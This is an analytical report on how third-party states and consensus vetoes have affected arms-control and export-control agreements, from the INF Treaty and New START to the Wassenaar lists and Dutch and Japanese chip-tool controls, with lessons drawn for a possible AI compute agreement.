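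West Germany did have to give up its 72 shorter-range Pershing IA missiles, for which the United States held the warheads. Moscow demanded in 1987 that these go too, and that August Chancellor Helmut Kohl announced that West Germany would scrap them once the superpowers had eliminated theirs. He made the promise unilaterally, outside the treaty, so the United States never had to negotiate over an ally's weapons.

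China gained a good deal from the INF Treaty without giving anything up. Gorbachev had planned to keep missiles carrying 100 warheads in Asia, but in July 1987 he agreed to destroy those too. China kept building missiles of the same class. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, the commander of American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95% of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China were a member.

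It is hard to say how much China's missile build-up contributed to the American exit from the INF Treaty. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile. When President Trump announced in October 2018 that he would leave the treaty, he mentioned both Russia's violation and China's missiles, but the formal notice was based on Russia's violation. The treaty ended in August 2019. It had survived decades of China's build-up, and the United States had spent more than four years trying to get Russia to comply. China probably reduced the American interest in saving a treaty that Russia was already breaking, but nobody can know whether the United States would have left over China alone.

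### New START and the argument over who must join

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It took effect in February 2011. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and that Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century.

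China had stayed outside these limits throughout. Its arsenal grew from between 100 and 200 warheads in 2006 to more than 600 in 2026, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures in RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026). The American under-secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, told a conference in Geneva that China would have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, and that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, refused to take part in talks. Beijing points out that the United States and Russia have about 4,000 warheads each (Mondo's *SAD poziva na novi nuklearni sporazum* (2026)).

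Russia has an equivalent demand. Its ambassador in Geneva said that Russia would join multilateral talks if Britain and France did. *В Совете Федерации указали на рост ядерных арсеналов Франции и Британии* (Aleshin, December 2026) quoted Alexei Meshkov, a senior Russian senator, who wants negotiators to count the West's combined strength. Meshkov claimed that the British and French arsenals had grown while Russia and the United States cut theirs. The usual estimates do not support that claim, since they put the British and French arsenals at roughly 500 warheads together, fewer than at the end of the Cold War, although Britain raised its ceiling in 2021.

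So each side now demands the inclusion of third parties whose participation the other cannot secure. Meeting both demands would expand the negotiation from two states to five and give China, Britain and France a veto they did not have in 2010.

New START expired because it allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the parties used in 2021. China's refusal did not end it. In September 2025, Putin proposed an interim arrangement under which both countries would keep to the limits for another year, and China had no means of stopping this. The United States let the proposal drop, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that includes China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). When the treaty expired, negotiators had reportedly discussed observing its limits informally for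 six months, but the Kremlin's spokesman said any extension would have to be formal.

Washington had some reason to want China included, but China may also have been a convenient reason to avoid limits. China's arsenal has at least tripled, and American planners now have to think about deterring two large rivals at once. But one more year at 1,550 warheads would have been a small concession, and would have left time to approach Beijing. Putin's offer also carried a condition that had nothing to do with China. Fakti.bg's *Reuters: US discusses nuclear arms treaty with Russia in Geneva* (2026) reports that he wanted the United States to avoid upsetting the nuclear balance, in particular by building up its missile defences. The Trump administration may have objected more to that condition than to China's absence.

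American officials met Russian and then Chinese counterparts in Geneva in late February, and held separate talks with Britain and France. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable for it and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

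The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports two details from the summit which suggest that China may be stalling rather than refusing outright. Xi left out his government's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. And Trump told Fox News that the Chinese ask whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to their build-up. If Trump's account is accurate, China has set a condition for halting its build-up, although a very demanding one. The Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, was less hopeful the next day. Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях* reports that he saw no grounds to expect formal talks soon, with two countries or three, and understood China's position to be unchanged.

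### The interim nuclear deal with Iran, 2013

The Joint Plan of Action, agreed in Geneva on 24 November 2013, was an interim arrangement between Iran and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed to freeze part of its nuclear programme for six months, renewable by agreement, in return for about $7 billion in sanctions relief.

France was not a third party in the usual sense, because it belonged to the negotiating group and in effect had a vote on the deal. But American and Iranian officials had worked out much of the text in secret talks in Oman, and the French saw it late. On 9 November the French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, warned on the radio against a "fool's game". He objected to Iran's unfinished heavy-water reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium for weapons and which nobody could safely bomb once it held fuel. He also objected to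 Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 20%, most of the way to weapons grade.

The ministers went home without a deal. Lower-level talks resumed on 20 November, and the ministers returned a few days later. Under the final text, Iran could not fuel the reactor, make more fuel for it or install its remaining components. Iran also had to dilute half of its 20% enriched uranium and convert the other half to a form less useful for weapons. It is uncertain how much of this France won. John Kerry, the American Secretary of State, said that the six powers, including France, had agreed on a text by the end of the first round and that Iran had been unable to accept it. Either way, a conditional objection from inside the group delayed the deal by about two weeks and probably made it stricter.

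Israel and the Gulf states had no seat in the talks. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, wanted an end to all enrichment and called the deal a "historic mistake". Saudi Arabia cautiously welcomed it in public, but its officials resented the secret talks. Neither country could vote on the text or withhold anything the deal needed, so they put pressure on their ally, the United States. Fifty-nine US senators backed a bill threatening new sanctions, which Iran said would end the deal. President Obama promised to veto the bill, and the Senate never voted on it.

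The freeze began in January 2014. Negotiators extended it repeatedly until, as intended, a fuller agreement replaced it in January 2016.

Its successor did not last. President Trump withdrew from it in May 2018, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Netanyahu had urged him to leave, and had presented stolen Iranian nuclear files on television eight days earlier. But Trump had already promised during his 2016 campaign to leave, so it is hard to tell how much Israel influenced the decision. Iran started exceeding the limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60% by 2021. Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and United Nations sanctions returned that September. The Korea Times noted that the leaders' declaration at Shenzhen did not mention the war in Iran.

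### Capability or consent?

| Agreement | Third parties and their power | What the parties did | How long it held | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | France and China: outside capability | Dropped France from the list of original parties; offered it nuclear help | Since October 1963 | Still in force |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Britain and France: outside capability | Soviet Union stated how many allied submarines it would tolerate | Five years, then informally | Planned expiry |
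| INF Treaty, 1987 | Britain and France: pressure on an ally; China: outside capability | Left all three out | 31 years | US exit after Russian violation, with China a further reason |
| New START, 2010 | China, Britain and France: outside capability | Left them out until 2026, then disagreed over who must join | 15 years, the last three with Russia's participation suspended | Expiry without a successor |
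| Iran interim deal, 2013 | France: a vote in the group; Israel and Gulf states: pressure on an ally | Tightened the terms; resisted new sanctions | Two years | Replaced by a fuller deal, which the US left in 2018 |

Third parties withheld consent in every case, yet the agreements lasted anywhere from two years to more than sixty, so consent explains very little about how long they held. Any pattern must come from something that differed between the cases or changed over time.

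The size of what outsiders could do, compared with the limit, is a better candidate. In 1972 the allied allowance of 144 launchers was about 15% of the Soviet ceiling at sea. China's whole arsenal in 2006 was roughly a tenth of the 1,550 warheads that New START would later allow each side. It is now about two fifths, and the American demand to include China has become much more insistent as the figure has risen. (This compares China's total stock with a limit on deployed warheads, so it overstates China's share, but the direction is clear.)

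The INF Treaty fits this pattern less well. Its limit was zero, so a single Chinese missile exceeded it, yet the treaty survived for three decades. The better comparison is probably between outside forces and all the forces the two parties kept, which were large. An agreement that leaves its members with large reserves can tolerate more activity by outsiders than one that leaves them with little.

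Capability also doesn't explain Russia's demand to include Britain and France. The two countries had about as many warheads when Russia signed New START without them as they have today. Russia renewed the demand after its relations with the West worsened. A government that has lost interest in a limit can always find a country that isn't bound by it, and it is hard to prove that the third party was only a pretext. Politics in Washington determined the outcome of the Iran deal. Nothing Israel or Saudi Arabia could build would have offset Iran's restraint.

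These five cases may also understate the influence of third parties, because states managed to conclude all five agreements. The table omits any deal that an outsider blocked at the drafting stage. The cases suggest only that a third party's refusal seldom destroyed an agreement that its members still wanted, not that third parties seldom block agreements.

### Weapons and dual-use goods

SALT I, the INF Treaty and New START limited weapons. The test ban also covers nuclear explosions for civil engineering, which both superpowers once planned, but its main target was weapons testing. Only the Iran deal directly addressed dual-use technology, since the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs.

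This weakens the comparison only a little for judging outside capability, because the members of a compute agreement would also have to judge what a state outside it could do with what it has. But nuclear arsenals changed slowly enough for governments to adjust. China took about twenty years to triple or quadruple its warheads, while the compute behind frontier AI models grows by that much in about a year, at the rate the UN Scientific Advisory Board reports. A few extra warheads also made little difference to two countries with thousands, whereas one forbidden training run might matter far more if Scher and colleagues are right about the danger.

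The four nuclear arms agreements offer no evidence about the supply veto. The United States and the Soviet Union built their own missiles, warheads and submarines, and no foreign company lost a customer when they stopped. Neither government needed a third country to share its sales records or turn away buyers. The Iran deal is a closer comparison, because sanctions relief required other countries to change what they bought and sold. But its nuclear limits applied only to Iran, which had agreed to them. A limit on AI chips would require the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea to restrain their own companies for the sake of an agreement between two other governments.

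## How do consensus rules let one state stop all the others?

The United States and the Soviet Union could sign their nuclear agreements without any other country's vote, but most international bodies that deal with weapons and dual-use technology work by consensus, which gives every member a formal veto. Members have used it against a nuclear test ban, a ban on making bomb material, export controls on chips and rules for autonomous weapons. In some of these cases, the other states found a way to proceed without the objector's agreement.

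### What counts as an objection

Consensus requires less than unanimity. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) explains that a body reaches consensus when no member formally objects, and that asking for a vote counts as objecting. A member can dislike a text, put its reservations on record and still let it pass. It can also "dissociate" itself from the parts it rejects. In July 2025 the United States dissociated itself from four paragraphs of a UN report on cyber security, complaining about references to gender and to the UN's development goals, but it did not block the report.

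Governments have preferred consensus in disarmament because it affects their own security, and because they expect states to carry out a decision that all of them accepted. The chair usually drafts the agenda and the text, but in the strictest forums members must approve even the agenda by consensus. The Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva, has to agree on a programme of work every year before it can negotiate anything, so a single objector can prevent negotiations for the whole year.

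Blocking is easy because the blocker wants things to stay as they are, which happens by default. It does not have to propose another text, and these bodies don't penalize objections. Objecting to the procedure is easier still, since the state need not admit that it opposes the substance. Other opponents can keep quiet and let one country take the blame. The main drawback for the blocker is diplomatic isolation, which matters less to a government that is already isolated or whose voters approve of the objection. Blocking does more harm to the other members. After several years of procedural fights in the UN's conventional weapons talks, Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025) noted that it had been hard to find a delegation willing to chair the next big conference.

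A single state has less power to block a text when the others can call a vote. In September 2024 Russia proposed an amendment to the Pact for the Future, a UN declaration, and said it would distance itself from the document if the amendment failed. According to Ebo and Prizeman, African states asked the General Assembly not to consider the amendment, and the Assembly agreed by 143 votes to 7. It then adopted the Pact without a vote, and Russia could register its disagreement but not hold up the text.

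A treaty binds only the states that join, so a state can stay free of it without blocking it. It may still block the treaty to stop other states from restraining themselves, or because it expects them to pressure it later. India feared such pressure in 1996.

### The nuclear test ban and its list of 44

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, including the underground ones that the 1963 treaty allowed. The Conference on Disarmament negotiated it between 1994 and 1996. India had called for a test ban since the 1950s, but by the end of the talks it opposed the text. It objected that the five recognised nuclear powers had not promised to disarm by a set date, and that they could keep improving their weapons through laboratory work.

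India also objected to the rule on entry into force, under which the treaty takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it. These are the states that took part in the Conference's 1996 session and that the International Atomic Energy Agency listed as having nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia had insisted on a rule that would bring in India, Pakistan and Israel, because they did not want to give up testing while those three could still test. India answered that no treaty could make India's signature a condition, and called the rule an attempt to coerce it.

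In August 1996 India refused to let the Conference adopt the text or forward it to the General Assembly. Australia then took the same text directly to the Assembly, where a majority was enough. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September, about three weeks after India's veto, by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions. Only Bhutan and Libya voted with India.

But they had not changed the text, so it still contained the list of 44 states. India could no longer stop the treaty's adoption, but it could still stop the treaty from taking effect, as could each of the other 43 states on the list. Some accounts of the talks suggest that India would have let the text through if the treaty had not required its ratification. If so, the attempt to include India created much of the obstacle.

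Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but have not ratified, and the US Senate voted the treaty down in October 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023. President Putin justified the withdrawal by pointing to the American failure to ratify.

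The treaty's history only partly supports the claim that such deals fail without the third party's consent. The list is the direct legal reason the treaty has not entered into force in thirty years. But India's refusal alone does not explain the delay, since eight other states would also have to change their minds, and several of them were central to the original bargain.

The treaty has still been of some use. Its members built a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which already operates and has detected every declared North Korean test. Since September 1996, only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have carried out nuclear explosions, and all three were outside the treaty. The larger powers' national moratoria on testing probably account for much of that restraint. But no member can demand an inspection at a suspected test site until the treaty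 enters into force.

### Pakistan and the material for bombs

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which negotiators call fissile material. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament agreed to negotiate a ban on producing it for weapons. The talks have taken place for only a few weeks, in 1998.

Before Pakistan blocked talks on the production ban, another dispute had delayed them for about a decade. China and Russia wanted parallel talks on weapons in space, which the United States opposed. In May 2009 the Conference agreed on a programme of work that included the ban. Pakistan went along with that decision, then stopped the Conference from carrying it out, and has openly opposed the talks since January 2010.

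Pakistan's stated reason is India's larger stock of fissile material. A ban on future production would not cover existing material, so in Pakistan's view it would make India's lead permanent. Pakistan also points to a 2008 decision by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the consensus body that coordinates nuclear exports, to exempt India from its usual rules. India can now import uranium for its power stations, which leaves more of its own uranium for weapons. Pakistan therefore wants any treaty to include existing stocks.

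Whether India's stock is larger depends on which material is counted. Independent estimates give the two countries broadly similar amounts of plutonium made for weapons, and Pakistan has also made several tonnes of highly enriched uranium for bombs. India clearly has more plutonium separated from power-reactor fuel. It says this plutonium is for future civilian reactors, but it has kept most of it outside international inspection. Because this plutonium can also be used in a weapon, the dispute is partly about dual-use material.

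Pakistan has set a condition, that existing stocks be included, and setting a condition is usually a sign of stalling rather than refusing. But Pakistan knows that India and most of the recognised nuclear powers reject this one. Pakistan is still producing material for weapons, so it benefits from each year of delay. Other governments may also be content to let Pakistan block the talks. India supports them in principle but is also still producing material for weapons.

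The General Assembly has twice voted to set up expert groups on a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, and Pakistan declined to take part in either. Nobody has used the Assembly to adopt such a ban, as Australia did with the test ban in 1996, when there was already a finished text. No finished text exists for a production ban. Without Pakistan and India, a ban would also bind mainly countries that have already stopped production. The United States, Russia, Britain and France all announced decades ago that they had stopped.

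### Russia and the Wassenaar lists

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that keeps common lists of weapons and dual-use goods whose export members should control. It replaced CoCom, a Western group that restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, the governments planning the change wanted to remove obstacles to Russia's access to high technology. They made Russia a founding member.

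To add an item to the common list, a government submits a proposal, and technical experts from the member states debate its wording. The annual plenary in Vienna must then approve it by consensus before each government writes the change into its own law. The process can take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. Each member still decides for itself whether to license a particular sale, so Russia has no say over whether Germany exports a laser, but its vote can keep the laser off the common list.

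EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) reports that Russia has vetoed new dual-use listings since 2022, the year it invaded Ukraine. The members debate in private, so the public evidence comes mostly from Russia's opponents. The European Commission (2025) attributed the small number of changes agreed in 2024 to "the behaviour of Russia following its war of aggression against Ukraine." Russia has also reportedly blocked the membership of Montenegro, which joined NATO in 2017. Türkiye, too, has long used the rule to keep out Cyprus, the only EU country that does not belong to the group.

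The veto has not stopped all work. In December 2025 the members agreed to update entries on lasers, cameras and seabed surveying equipment, and to remove some temperature sensors and underwater lights, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). Several of the recent changes relax controls. Over the same period, the Australia Group, which Russia never joined, tightened its control on machines that build DNA or RNA chains. It now covers machines that can build chains longer than 500 bases, down from 1,500. One comparison proves little, but it fits the view that Russia's vote, not a general loss of interest, holds up new controls at Wassenaar.

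### Going ahead as "Wassenaar minus one"

The other members cannot expel Russia. Wassenaar has no procedure for doing so, and creating one would need Russia's agreement. Instead, many of them have put the blocked items on their own national lists, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one". France did so in February 2024, and Britain, Canada, Japan and others followed that year. In September 2024 the United States began exempting exports of 24 listed technologies from individual licences when the buyer's country has equivalent controls. CSIS counted eleven countries that qualified for at least some of the technologies.

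EU governments belong to Wassenaar individually, but the Commission doesn't, so in most fields it cannot legally create its own controls. It can only update the EU list to match commitments that member states have made. In May 2025 all the member states told the Commission that they had accepted further commitments. The law firm Covington's *The EU's strategic use of sanctions and export controls in 2026* (2026) describes how the Commission treated these as arising from the states' membership of Wassenaar, although Wassenaar itself had not adopted them.

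On 8 September 2025 the European Commission adopted an update to the EU's export control list that added quantum computers, advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, among other items. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports that the Commission acted to sidestep the Russian veto. The update took effect in November, and Britain introduced similar entries the following month.

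A second round of EU controls took effect on 20 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The 2025 list covered chips that score at least 6,000 on a standard measure of peak computing power. The new list also covers data-centre chips that score between 1,600 and 6,000 if they have enough computing power per square millimetre. Nvidia's H100 scores nearly 16,000 on its published specifications, so the 2025 list already covered it. Nvidia's older A100 scores about 5,000, which was too low for the 2025 list, but it is dense enough to fall under the new one. The EU also added several machines used with extreme ultraviolet lithography.

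Supporters argue that matching national lists close gaps that the veto had opened. Inside the EU's single market, a company can move a controlled item to a member state that does not control it and export it from there. Uncoordinated national lists had made this easier, and both the Commission and some industry groups complained about the inconsistency. For chips, leaving Russia out also weakens the controls very little, because Russia can block decisions at Wassenaar but makes nothing advanced that the other members need.

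Critics worry more that other countries will drop out. India, Türkiye, Mexico and South Africa belong to Wassenaar, but a smaller group could agree on a list without consulting them. CSIS warns that an attempt to exclude Russia could turn "minus one" into "minus several". European governments also fear that a new group would look like an alliance against China. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel are not members of Wassenaar but use similar lists, and outsiders may be less willing to follow a looser set of national lists. The countries in the smaller group can also disagree, as they have over chipmaking tools.

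A common control list also does little without enforcement. Export-controlled Western components still reach Russian weapons factories through traders in China, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere, according to a European Parliament briefing quoted by WorldECR.

On balance, the work-around has achieved its narrow aim. Within about two years of the first national lists, all 27 EU countries had binding controls on items that Russia had kept off the common list. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* observes that states increasingly act alone or through other frameworks, but that nobody has seriously tried to dismantle the existing groups. Wassenaar's 2026 plenary, its thirtieth anniversary meeting, was scheduled for December in Vienna, with South Korea as chair.

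### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty sets standards for exports of conventional weapons, from rifles to warships. A member must refuse to export weapons if it knows the buyer would use them for genocide or certain war crimes. The UN conference that negotiated the treaty worked by consensus, which the United States had demanded as a condition for taking part.

On 28 March 2013, the last day of the conference, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the final text. Mexico suggested that the chair adopt it anyway, arguing that the UN had no fixed definition of consensus and that three states should not be able to stop all the rest. Russia opposed this reading, and the conference ended without a treaty. Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3. Another 23 states abstained, including China, India and Russia.

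Up to this point, the Arms Trade Treaty had followed the same course as the test ban. Unlike the test ban, however, it could enter into force once any fifty states had ratified it, so the three objectors had no further means of delaying it. It entered into force in December 2014. By August 2026 it had 118 parties, according to The Brussels Times' *EU arms export rules face scrutiny as global conflicts sustain illicit trade*.

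The easier rule let the treaty start without some of the countries that matter most to it. The United States, the world's largest arms exporter, signed in 2013 but never ratified, and President Trump announced in 2019 that it would not. Russia and India have not signed. China abstained in 2013 but joined in 2020, so countries that stay out at first may still join later. EU countries, all of them parties, account for about a quarter of the global arms trade by the EU's estimate. The treaty therefore covers a substantial part of the trade, but not sales between two countries outside it.

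### Autonomous weapons in Geneva, 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a UN treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties make decisions by consensus. They have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, for more than a decade. By September 2026, 70 of the parties supported negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), but under the consensus rule this majority could not start negotiations on its own.

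The matter came before the Convention's Review Conference, which meets every five years, on 16 November. The week before, at two smaller meetings on mines and explosive remnants, Russia had refused to approve the agendas without limits on observer organisations, particularly the European Union, which had used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons* that Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and only "in a non-politicised manner". If any state complained, the whole segment would have to stop. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Both meetings ended without an agenda.

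Russia then blocked the agenda on the Review Conference's opening day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The delegates eventually discussed autonomous weapons, but had less time to do so. The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened. By Thursday evening someone had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the "protocol" became an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning on Saturday the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and ninety minutes later both were gone. The final text asks states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and leaves its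 legal status open. Løvold works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and parts of his account come second-hand from closed meetings, but news agencies describe the same result.

Russia took most of the blame, but it was probably not the only state that liked the outcome. Before the conference, the United States had proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). Diplomats quoted in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays reporting by *The Guardian*, said that American delegates had sought a text everyone could accept while Russia deliberately obstructed. Even so, the United States avoided a commitment to binding rules without having to block one itself. WGCU lists France and Germany among the countries that wanted binding rules, but Antena 3 lists them among those that preferred a non-binding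 agreement. Among states that build these weapons, support for a treaty may therefore be weaker than the public counts suggest.

Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" because states now have two years to produce something and a binding treaty remains possible. But making the instrument binding will again require consensus, so Russia keeps its veto and can use it again in 2028.

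### What leaving the forum achieves

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons now talk about negotiating it elsewhere, as other states have done before. When talks on landmines stalled under the same Convention, a group of states negotiated a separate ban, which they signed in Ottawa in 1997. Another group did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. As with the test ban and the Arms Trade Treaty, the formal veto over a text was weak once enough states were willing to move to another forum.

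None of these moves bound the objector. The United States, Russia, China and India have all joined the protocol on blinding lasers, which the Convention's members adopted by consensus in 1995, but none of them has joined the landmine treaty. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefits of consensus, because armies had invested little in blinding lasers and a great deal in mines. Still, it suggests that states that leave a consensus forum usually gain a stronger text but lose the most heavily armed members.

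A treaty can still influence states outside it. The United States never joined the landmine ban, but over time it stopped deploying mines and reduced its stocks, as WGCU notes. Russia also stayed outside and has gone on using mines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia. Russia had no power to prevent the treaty's adoption, but more than a quarter of a century later its capability had undone part of the agreement.

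Bypassing a veto works best when the objecting state has little power over the technology beyond its vote. Russia could keep advanced chips off the Wassenaar list, but it does not make them, and the countries that do could control them without its help. Pakistan and India make the material that a production ban would cover, so a vote at the UN General Assembly could give other states a treaty without changing what either country produces. Autonomous weapons are closer to the case of Pakistan and India. Russia and the United States are among the leading developers, and a treaty negotiated elsewhere would leave both free to continue unless its example, or pressure from its members, persuaded them to stop.

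## Why do allied suppliers stall controls on chipmaking tools?

Russia could keep chipmaking tools off the Wassenaar list only by objecting, but the Netherlands and Japan have more power because their companies make the tools. Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep advanced chipmaking equipment out of China, but it cannot do so alone. The Dutch company ASML sells lithography machines that no American company makes, and Japan's Tokyo Electron competes with American suppliers of other equipment. Both governments agreed to help, but later and with narrower rules than the United States wanted. Congress is considering a bill that would set them a deadline, much as it threatened American allies in 1951.

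### CoCom and the threat to cut off aid

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, began work in Paris in January 1950. The United States, its main NATO allies and later Japan used it to agree on lists of goods they would not sell to communist states. It was not based on a treaty, and any member could block an addition to the lists. Western European countries had long sold machinery to Eastern Europe in return for grain and timber, so the controls cost them more than they cost the United States, which traded very little with the Soviet bloc.

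In October 1951 Congress passed the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act, usually called the Battle Act after its sponsor, Representative Laurie Battle. A country that knowingly let its companies ship strategic goods to the Soviet bloc would lose American military and economic aid. The cut-off was automatic for weapons and nuclear materials, but for other goods the president could continue the aid if stopping it would damage American security.

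Presidents relied on that exception whenever an ally broke the rule, and no country ever lost its aid under the Act. In 1952 a Danish shipyard delivered a tanker to the Soviet Union under a contract signed before the Act, and President Truman let Denmark keep its aid. At the end of the year he did the same for Britain, France and Italy, whose companies were also completing earlier orders.

Historians disagree about how much the threat achieved. Allied controls were strictest in the early 1950s, when American aid was large, which suggests that the threat mattered. But this was also during the Korean War, when European governments feared the Soviet Union enough to restrict much of this trade anyway. After the armistice, Britain pressed for a shorter Soviet list, and in 1954 the members cut it sharply.

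The members did not shorten the list for China, which had been stricter since 1952 because Chinese troops were fighting in Korea. After 1954 it barred about 200 items that members could legally sell to the Soviet Union. China could get many of these through the Soviet Union by paying for the extra transport, so Western exporters lost sales while the stricter list kept little out of China. Britain, which also had Hong Kong's trade to consider, tried to negotiate a compromise with Washington. When that failed, it announced on 30 May 1957 that it would apply the Soviet list to China too.

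Most other CoCom members followed Britain within months. President Eisenhower was unhappy but did not punish Britain, which by then received little American economic aid. The allies had dropped only the controls they no longer thought worthwhile, and CoCom itself survived until 1994. The United States kept its own embargo on China until 1971.

### From October 2022 to September 2023

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and of American chipmaking equipment to Chinese factories capable of making advanced chips. The equipment rule applied to factories making processors with a 14- or 16-nanometre process or newer, and to those making the more advanced kinds of memory. The department also barred American citizens and residents from helping these factories, so ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

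Most of ASML's machines were still outside the American rules. The Netherlands had kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019, but the company also sells deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light of a longer wavelength. The best of these are immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. A chipmaker can make smaller features than the machine could print in one pass by exposing the same layer several times. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, uses DUV machines to make Huawei's Ascend 950 AI processor, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The method is slow, and industry insiders think only about 40% of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80%.

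American toolmakers lost sales immediately and complained that foreign rivals could take their customers. On 27 January 2023, after talks in Washington, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding that the Dutch and Japanese governments would introduce their own controls, but the three countries published no text.

Japan proposed rules for 23 types of equipment on 31 March 2023, and they took effect on 23 July. The Dutch trade minister told parliament about the planned controls on 8 March, but the government didn't publish its regulation until 30 June, and it took effect on 1 September. The regulation covered ASML's more advanced immersion machines but left out two older models. ASML also obtained licences to ship some of the restricted machines until the end of the year. On 1 January 2024, ASML announced that the Dutch government had partly revoked one of these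 licences, reportedly after American officials intervened.

Japan took nine and a half months to follow the American rules with its own, and the Netherlands took almost eleven, or nearly fifteen if the licensed shipments are included. Both governments had a specific task and a date, which usually suggests that a state means to act. They had to write national regulations, and they had reason to fear China's reaction. Three days after the Dutch regulation appeared, China announced export licensing for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. But neither government tried to freeze deliveries while it prepared its rules, so its companies could keep selling during those months.

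### What China bought in the meantime

According to Chinese customs data, China's imports of chipmaking equipment in the third quarter of 2023 were nearly double those of a year earlier, and its imports of lithography equipment from the Netherlands rose more than sixfold.

ASML's accounts show the same rise over a longer period. The company reports China's share of machine sales separately from its share of all sales, including servicing. This probably explains why *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026) gives China's share for 2025 as 33%, while *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) gives 29.1%.

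| Year | China's share of ASML's machine sales | China's share of ASML's total sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% | 14% |
| 2023 | 29% | 26% |
| 2024 | 41% | 36% |
| 2025 | 33% | 29% |
| 2026 | – | About 20% (expected) |

In 2023, ASML attributed its shipments to China to a backlog of orders rather than a rush to buy before the ban. It said that most of the machines had been ordered in 2022 or earlier, when demand was so high that it could fill less than half of its Chinese customers' orders. When chipmakers elsewhere postponed their deliveries in 2023, ASML sent the machines to China instead.

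ASML had an interest in making this claim, but delivery times support it. An immersion machine typically took a year or more to deliver, so few of those ordered after the January understanding could have arrived by December unless ASML moved the buyer up the queue.

Sales to China also kept rising after the gap had closed. They made up almost half of ASML's machine sales in the first half of 2024, when its best immersion machines were no longer available there. China's share of sales also climbed to around 40% in the 2024 financial years of Applied Materials and Lam Research, American companies whose government had acted at once. They were selling equipment for older processes, which the American rules still allowed. Chinese chipmakers were evidently expanding on a large scale with state support, and some were probably buying uncontrolled machines in case the next round of rules covered them.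 A quicker Dutch decision in 2023 would not have stopped this buying, and might have made it start sooner.

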